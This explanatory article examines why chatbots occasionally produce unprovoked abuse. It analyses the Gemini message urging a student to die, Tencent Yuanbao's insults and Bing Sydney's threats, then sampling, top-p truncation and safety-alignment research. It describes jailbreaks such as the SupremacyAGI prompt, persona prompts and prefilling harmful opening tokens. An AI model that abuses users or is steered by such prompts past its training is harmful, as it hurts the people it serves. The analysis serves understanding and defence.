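# Why well-behaved AI assistants occasionally turn hostile

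## What is an unexplained hostile outburst?

In November 2024 a student in Michigan was using Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, for homework on the problems of ageing adults when it produced a message calling him "a burden on society" and urging him to die. The student said he had done nothing to incite it, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*.

A hostile outburst is abusive, threatening or self-harm-urging text aimed at a user who did not ask for it and did not visibly provoke it. The lack of a request or visible provocation distinguishes it from other hostile text. Outbursts are rare in the large commercial chatbots. Their content fits categories that safety researchers already use. *AICompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that judge the safety of companion chatbots, has a category for verbal aggression, meaning direct and explicit abusive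 or hostile language, and a separate one for self-harm and suicide. The Gemini message would fall under both.

The word "visibly" matters because a screenshot shows only a small part of what a chatbot's reply depends on. The reply depends on the context, which is everything the underlying model reads before it replies. Besides the user's latest message, that can include earlier turns, stored memories, files, retrieved web pages and a system prompt (the operator's instructions, which are usually hidden from the user). After the Gemini message appeared, some forum users claimed that somebody had manipulated the chatbot into writing it, and Google did not answer CBS News' specific questions about whether that was possible. The label "unexplained" is therefore provisional, since the full context may reveal a cause.

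### What the definition leaves out

Some users ask for abuse directly. OpenAI's explanation of its rules for model behaviour gives the example of a user who asks for a roast, a request the model should generally put above its default policy against abuse. Other users get abuse with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a prompt from February 2024 in which users addressed Microsoft's Copilot as "SupremacyAGI" and complained of a legal duty to worship it. Copilot demanded obedience and threatened users with torture. A screenshot showing only the reply would look like an outburst. Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and patched it within days.

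Jailbreaks change behaviour so much that an investigator has to rule them out early. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested three openly available models with prompts that assigned them a harmful character. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful, against 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions came without the jailbreak. (The questions themselves invited harmful answers, so even the lower range is no estimate of how often outbursts happen.)

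Role-play also falls outside the definition. If a user and a chatbot are writing a story and the villain threatens the hero, the threat is part of what the user asked for. The assigned role accounts for much of the hostility in such cases. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from a model's normal assistant character, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers. The boundary is less clear when the user drops the story and the insults continue, but those replies would count as outbursts because the user is no longer asking for them.

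A more common and probably graver danger is a chatbot that gradually comes to agree with a distressed user's dark thoughts. In one of Lu and colleagues' test conversations, a simulated user grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model was cautious at first, then claimed a special bond, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, all in a warm tone. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that when users disclosed suicidal or self-harming thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases. Those logs come from conversations that had already gone badly, so the figure does not apply to ordinary users. A chatbot that agrees in this way is following the user's lead, unlike in an outburst such as the Gemini message, which had no connection to the homework being discussed.

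Finally, AI systems sometimes give harmful advice in a friendly tone. In 2024 reporters found Google's AI recommending that people eat at least one small rock a day. Google responded in part by limiting satirical and humour sites in its health answers, which suggests that the system had treated a joke as fact. That mistake does not explain a message that tells its reader to die.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

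Underneath a chatbot is a large language model, a program that computes how a text is likely to continue. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google Cloud, in its developer documentation, puts a token at about four characters and 100 tokens at roughly 60 to 80 words. A reply comes about in a loop:

1. The chatbot's software assembles the context into one long text that breaks off where the assistant's reply should begin.
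2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one.
3. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This is sampling.
4. The software appends that token to the context, and the model computes new probabilities. The loop runs until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

So the probability of a whole reply is a product of many smaller ones. If the context is $c$ and the reply consists of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

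$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The Gemini message ran to about 60 words, which by Google's rule of thumb means 75 to 100 tokens, each drawn separately. Each token changes the odds for the next, so the draws were not independent pieces of bad luck. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a repeated phrase becomes more probable with every repetition. Much of the Gemini message repeats a single sentence pattern. Once the first hostile sentence was in the context, more of the same may well have been the most likely continuation, so the start of the message most needs explaining.

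Two settings shape each draw. The model's raw output is a score $u$ for each token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with a formula that includes the temperature $t$:

$$p_l = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{k}\exp(u_k/t)}$$

Here $p_l$ is the probability of token $l$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At temperature $t = 1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that every token keeps some probability, even one that makes no sense in the context, because an exponential is never zero. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the gibberish that GPT-2 produced under unrestricted sampling on this "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, which were each improbable but together came up too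 often.

Their remedy was top-p truncation, which they called nucleus sampling. The software keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$, discards the others, and rescales what remains so that it sums to one. Suppose a model is about to begin a reply in a homework chat and has only five tokens to choose from, with these invented probabilities:

| First token | $t = 1$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 2$ | $t = 1$, then top-p with $p = 0.95$ |
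|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.50 | 0.734 | 0.348 | 0.515 |
| The | 0.25 | 0.183 | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| Here | 0.15 | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.155 |
| This | 0.07 | 0.014 | 0.130 | 0.072 |
| Purple | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.085 | 0 |

At $t = 1$ the running totals are 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.97. The fourth token takes the total past 0.95, so the software keeps four tokens, drops "Purple" and divides each remaining probability by 0.97. The result can depend on whether truncation or temperature comes first. Google Cloud describes truncating first and applying temperature last, which excludes "Purple" at any temperature. If a system applied a temperature of 2 first, the top four tokens would total only about 0.915, so the system would keep "Purple" too.

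The token "This", which opened the Gemini message, survives truncation in the table. Top-p removes nonsense well, but because it works one token at a time, it cannot exclude a hostile reply in which every token was a reasonable choice at its own step. The relevant quantity for outbursts is the tail probability of hostile replies as a group, which is the small but non-zero total probability of all the hostile replies a model could give in a particular context.

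Outsiders have less and less control over these sampling settings. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 64 candidate tokens per step for that model, which came out in July 2026. The model ignores any other values a developer supplies, and Google is extending this change to all later Gemini models. This doesn't show how Google had configured Gemini in November 2024.

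### Where the assistant comes from

The probabilities come from training. In the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict how text continues in documents such as books, news articles, code and web forum arguments. The result is a base model, which is not yet an assistant. If asked for the capital of France, a base model may well continue with more questions about capitals, because lists of such questions are common online. But Understanding AI explains that the same model will answer "Paris" if the prompt labels the question as a user's and leaves a space for an assistant's answer.

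To predict dialogue well, a model has to capture how different speakers talk. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who can write many characters, which it calls personas. The helpful assistant is one persona, but a base model can just as well continue a villain's speech or a forum user's tirade.

Post-training is the later stage that makes the assistant the model's default persona. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained a base model on chats written by people. It then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's replies, and used the rankings to make highly ranked kinds of reply more likely. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as mostly selecting and refining one persona while leaving the model's knowledge of the others in place, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

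Researchers can also look inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and certain patterns in them tend to accompany recognisable traits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls patterns that control character traits "persona vectors". To find a pattern for the assistant persona, Lu and colleagues calculated the difference between a model's average activations when it answered as its usual self and when it played other characters.

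Steering means adding such a pattern to a model's activations, or removing it, while the model is writing. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When Lu and colleagues steered it away from the assistant pattern, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering gives stronger evidence than observation that a pattern causes a behaviour, because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

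### Three questions that people confuse

People who ask why a chatbot became hostile toward someone may be asking why the model can produce hostile text at all, why it did so in that particular conversation, or why nothing stopped the text before the user saw it.

Training explains, at least in outline, how a model can produce abuse. A model that has learned from human writing has learned insults, and the temperature formula leaves every token some chance of being chosen. But the same training also produces the polite replies, so it cannot by itself explain why one homework chat ended in abuse. Either something about the conversation or the system was different, or the abuse was an unlikely result of random sampling. The last question concerns the safeguards around the model, such as filters that check a reply before it reaches the screen. Google says Gemini has safety filters, but a filter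 failure would explain only how the message reached the user, not why the model generated it.

Google's public statement on the Gemini case shows how easily an answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to the others. The company told CBS News that large language models sometimes give "non-sensical" responses, and that this was one. That explanation concerns capability, and it fits poorly because the message was fluent and directed at its reader. Google also said it had taken action to prevent similar outputs, which could mean a change to the model, to a filter or to something else. The statement doesn't explain why that student got that reply.

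### The candidate explanations

Six explanations are worth testing:

- The context was ordinary, the hostile reply had a very small tail probability, and sampling happened to land on it.
- A fault in the software or hardware that runs the model corrupted the computation or delivered the wrong text.
- Something in the context that the user could not see, or did not notice, made hostile text a likely continuation.
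- The model moved away from its assistant persona during the conversation, a change that researchers call persona drift, and a less friendly character took over.
- A long run of complaints and failed corrections made an exasperated reply more probable, as it would be in a transcript of two people quarrelling.
- Training left hostile text closer to the surface than the developer knew, whether through the documents the model learned from or through later training with unintended side effects.

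These causes can combine because they act at different points in the process. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting antisemitic comments on the social network X. xAI blamed a software update that had added instructions to the bot's context, including one about not being afraid to offend. Understanding AI considers it plausible that there was then a second cause: the bot could read users' reactions to its worst posts, and these pushed it further into the role. The Grok chatbot on xAI's own website had no feed of users' reactions and did not change in the same way. But xAI said the faulty update was upstream of the bot on X, so the website chatbot may not have received the added instructions either, and the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the audience.

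## What happened in the documented cases?

The Gemini message of November 2024 is the best documented of the known outbursts because nearly everything the student typed also became public. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has confirmed two more recent cases, but less of the surrounding conversation is public.

### Gemini, November 2024

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student, was doing homework beside his sister Sumedha when the message appeared. The Australian magazine Information Age reported that she posted screenshots on Reddit with a link to the chat. Morales writes in *Gemini AI tells the user to die* that she also reported the chat to Google. The Reddit link led to a page on Google's site where anyone could read the conversation.

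A saved copy of that page, Gemini's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults* (2024), contains 20 messages from the user. The first asked how older adults can make their income last after retirement and what social workers can do to help. Six of the next seven asked Gemini to rework or lengthen a text, for example by putting it in paragraphs or including certain terms. Of the other twelve, eight contained quiz questions, most still with labels such as "Question 5 options" attached, and the rest were short essay questions on topics such as self-esteem, memory and attention. Five of the eight quiz messages were about the abuse or neglect of old people, so lists of hitting, intimidation and neglect recur throughout the context.

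The user was curt but never hostile. He didn't complain even when Gemini was asked to identify psychological abuse and wrongly chose financial blackmail over harassment and intimidation. The closest he came to a reproach was telling it not to change the punctuation.

Unlike the earlier messages, the last one contained two true-or-false questions instead of one. The first was a statement about children in households headed by a grandparent. After it came the line "Question 16 (1 point)", the word "Listen", several blank lines, and a statement that people's social networks expand as they begin to age. A normal reply would have been "False" and a sentence or two of explanation. One user in *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die"*, a thread on Google's developer forum, thought the stray text was part of the test's web page and had been pasted by accident. If so, "Listen"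 was probably the label of a read-aloud button, though some readers suspected a hidden spoken instruction.

Reddy told a local station that he had used Gemini several times before without trouble, according to CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die"*, but his word is the only evidence for this. Much better evidence establishes that Gemini produced the message. The chat was on Google's site, Google treated the reply as Gemini's own, and CIMPLE Explorer (2024), a database of fact-checks, lists a rating of "credible" from the fact-checking site Snopes. This evidence doesn't rule out a possibility raised by MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die*, that the model had also read an attached document or custom instructions that readers of the page could not see.

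In statements to the press over the following days, Google called the reply "non-sensical". Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reported that Google also said on X that this seemed to be "an isolated incident specific to this conversation" and that it was disabling further sharing or continuation of the chat. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'* reported that Google investigated and found no systemic problem, but could not rule out that someone had maliciously tried to elicit the reply, which left open whether it was unprovoked. In these statements, Google did not identify the model version (MSPoweruser thought it was Gemini 1.5 Flash) or describe any hidden part of the context.

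### Who received the "But I don't want to" drafts?

Two days after the chat became public, a second set of screenshots circulated on X. Someone had answered the hostile message with "But I don't want to", and Gemini had again urged the person to die. The screenshots showed drafts, which are alternative versions of a single reply. PPC Land presented both sets of screenshots as one incident with one user, which could lead readers to think Reddy was the one pleading with the chatbot.

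Reddy almost certainly didn't write the follow-up message. Kol Tregaskes, who shared the screenshots, attributed it to another X user, Snazzah, in a post that PPC Land's own article embeds. Google's promise to disable "continuation" fits this, since it implies that people who opened the shared chat could continue it. Snazzah most likely opened Reddy's chat from the public link and typed the next message. This is an inference, but nothing in the saved conversation suggests that Reddy replied at all.

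The hostile message was already in the context when Gemini wrote the drafts, so they are weak evidence of how often it turns hostile without warning. But they show that Gemini did not reliably recover after the hostile message. It is unclear how badly it failed, because PPC Land states both that all three drafts were harmful and that the third offered crisis resources.

PPC Land also reports a claim by an X user, sasuke_420, that the bad replies came up "pretty often" when a message ended with one extra space, and stopped after a short wait or a change of account. If the claim is true and referred to Reddy's last message, a hostile reply was not especially unlikely in that context, and we would need to explain the context, or the state of Google's system that day, rather than a rare chance output. But the claim may have concerned Snazzah's continuation instead. PPC Land writes that multiple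 users verified the incident, but it names only this one and gives no count of attempts. Google later disabled the chat, which removed the easiest way for outsiders to check.

### Yuanbao, January and February 2026

Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao, which is part of the company's messaging app WeChat, has tens of millions of daily users. On 2 January 2026, a user with the handle Jianghan wrote on the social network RedNote that Yuanbao had insulted him twice within two hours while he was asking it to fix and modify code. The Star's *It's HAL out there* reports that the chatbot called a request dumb, asked whether he couldn't debug it himself and told him to get lost. The work was routine, and Capital FM's *AI chatbot insults user, calling request 'stupid' and saying 'get lost'* reports that an emoji or sticker feature had stopped responding to double-clicks.

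Jianghan posted screenshots and a screen recording. Neither is conclusive alone, since anyone can alter the text of a web page before recording it. Tencent removed the doubt by apologising the next day. *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had checked its logs and that the user had done nothing wrong to trigger the reply. The Star quotes the company's explanation, "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". The user had deleted his post by the following Monday.

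Tencent also denied that a member of staff had written the insults. People had already wondered in December 2025 whether employees were typing Yuanbao's replies on social platforms, because the replies were so personable. Tencent answered then that the model alone produced every reply labelled as AI-generated (Zhitongcaijing, 2026). Outsiders can't inspect the logs, so they have only Tencent's word for the January denial. It is still easy to believe, because an employee would have had to step into one private coding session, out of all those running that day, to write insults about a sticker button.

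It is unclear how many users were affected and which model produced the insults. TechNode wrote that "multiple users" had shared evidence, but The Star describes a single complainant, and Tencent's apology refers to one user. At the time, Yuanbao offered both Tencent's own Hunyuan model and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the apology as quoted in the press, Tencent did not say which model had produced the insults.

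It happened again about six weeks later, on Chinese New Year's Eve, when a man in Xi'an was using Yuanbao to make a greeting image. According to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026), he gave about five commands because he kept finding the results unsatisfactory. The earlier images were poor but harmless. The last one had an obscene insult about his mother in place of the wish for a happy new year and a smooth career. He said he had used no prohibited words or suggestive expressions.

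Tencent confirmed this case too. It attributed the insult to abnormal output while the model was processing a conversation with several exchanges, and said it had corrected the problem. It had already promised in January to prevent similar incidents, so either that work failed or the February insult had a different cause. The second is plausible because an image request usually passes through more steps than a text reply. A language model may write the caption, or instructions for a separate image generator. The insult could have arisen at either stage, and Tencent did not say which.

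### Bing's "Sydney" and some borderline reports

Users had encountered hostile chatbots earlier, most famously in February 2023, when Microsoft added one to its Bing search engine. The chatbot called itself Sydney, an early code name for the product. Fortune (2024) later described its replies as lengthy, highly personal and odd. Much of what made it famous doesn't meet the definition of a hostile outburst. In its best-known conversation, which lasted about two hours, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* asked about its "shadow self", and it declared its love for him. It also accused and threatened other users, some after they goaded it and some after they only disagreed with it.

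Microsoft's explanation was more specific than anything Google or Tencent has offered since. In a blog post that month, it said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or let users provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Microsoft then temporarily capped conversations at five exchanges. The explanation can be tested, because it predicts that trouble should increase with session length. The cap was a poor test because it also cut short arguments and gave users less time to probe the chatbot, so fewer incidents afterwards would not show that length was to blame.

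A year later Copilot, the successor to Bing's chatbot, told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care whether they lived or died. It had just used several emojis while apologising for using them. Microsoft said it was investigating (Davalos and Bass, 2024, *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*). It is hard to say whether the user was sincere or testing the chatbot.

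Reports from 2025 and 2026 include several that resemble outbursts but don't meet the definition, or lack good evidence:

- In 2025 Gemini produced streams of harsh criticism aimed at itself, not at the user, when coding tasks went badly. Grok's posts of July 2025 were hostile enough, but they followed a change to its instructions.
- In the summer of 2026 ChatGPT began swearing in ordinary chats, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* and Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) reported. The swearing was casual and not directed against anyone. Hi-News.ru noted that it coincided with a new model for free users, a link that OpenAI had not confirmed.
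- Workalizer, a software vendor, described a user who typed rows of dots to Gemini in April 2026 and received a tirade of insults. The evidence consists of the user's own screenshots, with no shared chat and no word from Google.
- Creative Good's *AI bots have begun showing their contempt for humans* discusses footage from October 2026 of an AI job interviewer. There is a recording in this case, but the man being interviewed was speaking gibberish on purpose to provoke the bot.

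### What the companies disclosed

| Case | Evidence that it is authentic | Visible context | Recurrence | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing "Sydney", February 2023 | Published conversations; Microsoft acknowledged the problem | Often long sessions, many with probing users | Many users affected | Long sessions confuse the model; it mirrors users' tone |
| Gemini, November 2024 | Public chat page; Google's confirmation | 20 homework messages, with stray test-page text in the last | One unverified claim | "Non-sensical" reply; isolated; manipulation not ruled out |
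| Yuanbao, January 2026 | Screenshots, recording, Tencent's check of its logs | Ordinary requests to change code | Twice within two hours | "Low-probability anomaly"; no human author |
| Yuanbao, February 2026 | User's account; Tencent's confirmation | About five requests for one image | No repeat reported by this user | Abnormal output in multi-turn dialogue |

Tencent's phrase "low-probability anomaly" sounds like a diagnosis, but it only says that the event was rare and unwanted. To see how little this rules out, let $P(c)$ be the share of a chatbot's replies that follow context $c$, and let $q(c)$ be the tail probability of a hostile reply in that context. The overall rate of outbursts is then

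$$r = \sum_c P(c)\,q(c).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a billion replies and ten are hostile. Every context may have carried the same risk of one in 100 million. Or the risk may have been zero in all but 20 contexts, which contained something that gave a hostile reply a 50% chance. The company could truthfully call each outburst a low-probability anomaly in either case. Of these two explanations, only the second involves a trigger that engineers could identify and remove. A software fault that struck ten times would also produce the same count.

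In the January case, something about Jianghan's session had probably raised the risk of an insult, because he received a second one within two hours. If the risk had been one in 100 million for every reply, a user who received 100 more replies after a first insult would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of another. The first insult could itself have raised the risk, if it was still in the context when the model wrote the second, so the repetition is weaker evidence about what caused the first.

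Google's phrase "isolated incident" also describes frequency. Tencent's February reference to multi-turn dialogue is closer to a causal explanation, but it is very broad, since nearly every long chat has several turns and hardly any end in an obscenity.

### How cases become public

These cases can't be used to estimate how common outbursts are. A case becomes known only if the user saves the reply, posts it and attracts enough attention for a journalist to report it. Mildly rude answers are rarely reported. Sumedha Reddy told CBS News that people who understood the technology had theories that "this kind of thing happens all the time", though she had never seen anything so malicious. Both could be true if most hostile replies are mild and the users who receive them don't post them.

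Incident databases don't correct for this, because they draw on the same news coverage. AI Incident Database's *Incident 845*, the entry for the Gemini message, rests on two press reports, and the database's entry for the January Yuanbao case rests on one, Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026). The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news reports automatically and uses an AI to write the summaries, which can present a company's description as a finding. OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* says Tencent confirmed that a rare anomaly was responsible. For the February insult, OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* calls the anomaly "the direct cause of this harm". Someone who read only the monitor might think an investigator had established the cause, but the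 only source for it is Tencent's apology.

Outbursts against blameless users are also more likely to make the news. Копылова observes in *Почему мы унижаем чат-ботов и чем это опасно для нас самих* that Gemini's abuse of a student made the press, while users' own curses at chatbots are too ordinary to report. A user who had been swearing at a chatbot for an hour before it swore back would have a much weaker story, and might prefer not to share the transcript. The known cases may therefore understate the connection between outbursts and users' behaviour. Requiring a transcript, a recording or a company's confirmation also biases the record toward large companies that answer journalists' questions over small companion apps that don't.

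The same caution applies to patterns among the cases, such as repeated requests for revision. Reddy asked for several rewrites, Jianghan wanted changes to code, and the man in Xi'an kept revising his image, but this doesn't show that revisions bring on hostility. People ask chatbots for revisions constantly, so some of the known cases would involve them even if they made no difference. Testing for a link would require knowing how common that many revisions are in ordinary conversations that end politely, and the companies have the logs to work that out.

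## Could chance or a software fault be the cause?

Tencent called the January insult a low-probability anomaly, which may have meant that the model sampled an unlikely response by chance. Whether chance could have produced the known outbursts depends on how unlikely such responses were and whether the sampling settings allowed them.

### A few unlikely tokens, then a likely tirade

Each token changes the odds for the next, so a long tirade needs bad luck only at the few tokens where the reply could turn hostile. After that, hostile text becomes the likely continuation. If the tokens were independent and each had a 1% chance, a given 80-token tirade would have a probability of $0.01^{80} = 10^{-160}$, and no chatbot would ever produce it.

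In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for tokens of this kind in replies by GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. At each token in a reply, they substituted other tokens that the model had considered fairly likely and had it finish the reply many times from each. In many replies a single token decided the final answer. On one question the model favoured the correct name up to token 34 and then switched abruptly to a wrong one. Some of the deciding tokens looked trivial, such as punctuation marks. But the experiment measured changes in the answers, not in their tone, so it doesn't show that one token can turn a polite reply abusive.

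Suppose that three branching tokens lie between a normal homework answer and a tirade. The first, with a probability of 0.002, makes the reply address the student instead of the question. After it, a token that turns the sentence against the student has a probability of 0.01. After that, a token that commits the reply to an insult has a probability of 0.05. If nearly everything that can follow is hostile, the tail probability along this route is

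$$0.002 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. The figures are invented, and a real model would have many such routes, whose probabilities add up.

Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that a reply carries on as it began. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured how much probability two base models gave to each successive token. The probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and stayed high in both the refusals and the harmful answers, which suggests that a model mostly continues in the direction a reply has already taken.

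### Safety training and the first few tokens

Post-training could in principle teach a model to break off after a bad start. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the models of the time had learned little of this. The base version of Meta's Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, without any safety training. Much of a safety-trained model's good behaviour could therefore come from a habit of opening with a refusal. The researchers also did the reverse and started safety-trained models' replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more of these tokens, the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

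Qi and colleagues think that training gives a model little practice in recovering from a harmful start. People don't naturally write examples in which harmful text is followed by a refusal. And a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful starts that training could penalise.

Lyu and colleagues add a mathematical reason. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so it learns little from training on the later tokens. They prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient at that position is initially smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, so training at first changes the model's predictions there only weakly. The constant $C$ limits how strongly the token scores respond to changes in the model. For $\epsilon = 0.02$ the bound is $0.2C$. But in open-ended text several wordings are usually acceptable,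 and Lyu and colleagues count even a probability of about 0.5 as high. At that level the bound is $C$, which restricts almost nothing. The proof describes a plausible mechanism, but the measurements are stronger evidence.

Researchers have since found ways to extend the effect of safety training further into a reply. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppresses unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. It's unclear how widely developers use such methods, and *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallow safety training as a known property of current models.

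All of this work concerns harmful requests that a model should refuse. A model has no reason to refuse a homework question, so the results apply to outbursts only by analogy. The analogy does fit the "But I don't want to" drafts, in which Gemini kept writing hostile text with its hostile message already in the context.

### When truncation rules the branch out

Top-p truncation is a serious problem for the chance explanation. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) describes the excluded tokens as unreachable. If the route to a hostile reply requires even one of those tokens at a branching point, the whole route is unreachable too.

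A token survives truncation only if the tokens more probable than it sum to less than $p$. The token itself and everything less probable must then sum to more than $1-p$. For a token with a probability of 0.002 and $p = 0.95$, this remainder must exceed 0.05. No token in it has a probability above 0.002, so it must contain more than $0.05/0.002 = 25$ tokens. The same calculation for all three branching tokens in the example gives the smallest number of tokens, counting the branching token itself, that must be equally or less probable:

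| Probability of the branching token | $p = 0.95$ | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At $p = 1$, the token always survives. At $p = 0.95$, the 0.002 token survives only where the model has many options, as it often does at the start of a sentence in an essay. It has fewer options in a factual answer, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that top-p may leave only one or two tokens when a model is confident. Reddy's last message contained true-or-false questions, and if the model had given 96% of the probability to one opening token, truncation at 0.95 would have ruled out every other opening. The stray text in the message may have made the model less certain than that.

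Some developers truncate less strictly. Anthropic typically sets $p$ to 0.99 or 0.999 for its Claude models, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), and at 0.999 every step in the example remains possible. Before attributing a message to chance, a developer should therefore check whether the settings in use at the time permitted every token in it. This takes one pass through the logged text, and if even one token was excluded, chance can't explain the message.

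Engineers can also test for chance by replaying the context at a lower temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to $t$ raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/t$. Compared with a favourite that has a probability of 0.5, the 0.002 token is 250 times less likely at $t = 1$ and 62,500 times less likely at $t = 0.5$. An unlucky draw should therefore almost never recur at a low temperature. If the hostile reply keeps coming back, chance played little part, because it was the model's most likely reply in that context.

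### How often models that seem safe give harmful replies

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of tail probabilities. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without any jailbreak. They first collected one reply per request with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and then drew 10,000 replies per request at a temperature of 1.0. Another model scored each reply for harm on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

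| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one greedy reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to about five requests when each was tested once, and to about 230 (74%) when each was tested 10,000 times. A request counted as unsafe if even one of its 10,000 replies was harmful, so 74% is not the share of replies that were harmful.

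That way of counting magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. Olmo-3-7B's result suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's replies. An error rate much above two in 100,000, spread evenly over the requests, would by itself have raised Olmo's figure above 17.9%. Some of the increase for the other models could still be error, but the large differences between models are hard to explain by the judge's mistakes alone.

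Drawing 10,000 replies for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model by steering. For the harmful requests, this meant weakening the "refusal direction", a pattern in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and then corrected for its bias. If $P(x \mid c)$ is the probability of reply $x$ under the normal model and $S(x \mid c)$ its probability under the steered one, the estimate of the tail probability from $k$ steered replies is

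$$\hat{q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i \mid c)}{S(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 steered replies are harmful and that each was 2,000 times as probable under the steered model as under the normal one. The estimate is then $0.3/2{,}000$, or 0.00015. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

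Angell and colleagues could also keep the two models close together by using the steered model for only the first few tokens and letting the normal model write the rest. This would be of little use if the normal model reliably broke off after a bad start, so the option is consistent with hostile responses that depend on a few tokens where the text could go either way, followed by a likely continuation.

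Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request without trying to trick the target model. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated probability of about one in eight million of giving a harmful reply. For the riskiest paraphrase, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%. This compares the original with the worst of 25 paraphrases, and nobody could check the smallest estimates by sampling replies directly. The high estimates are more reliable because ordinary sampling from the riskiest paraphrases quickly produced harmful replies.

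But all of these requests were for something harmful, and the harmful replies complied, whereas in an outburst the user asks for something harmless and gets abuse. Angell and colleagues also tested harmless questions, but for flattery and invented facts, not hostility. They chose questions that led the model toward those faults, because a typical safe prompt has a negligible probability of producing either. So we can't use their figures to estimate how often a homework chat ends in insults. The paraphrasing result may matter more for outbursts than the main estimates do. If rewording a request can change the risk a thousandfold or more, there's little reason to think that all ordinary conversations carry the same risk.

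### Two insults in one session

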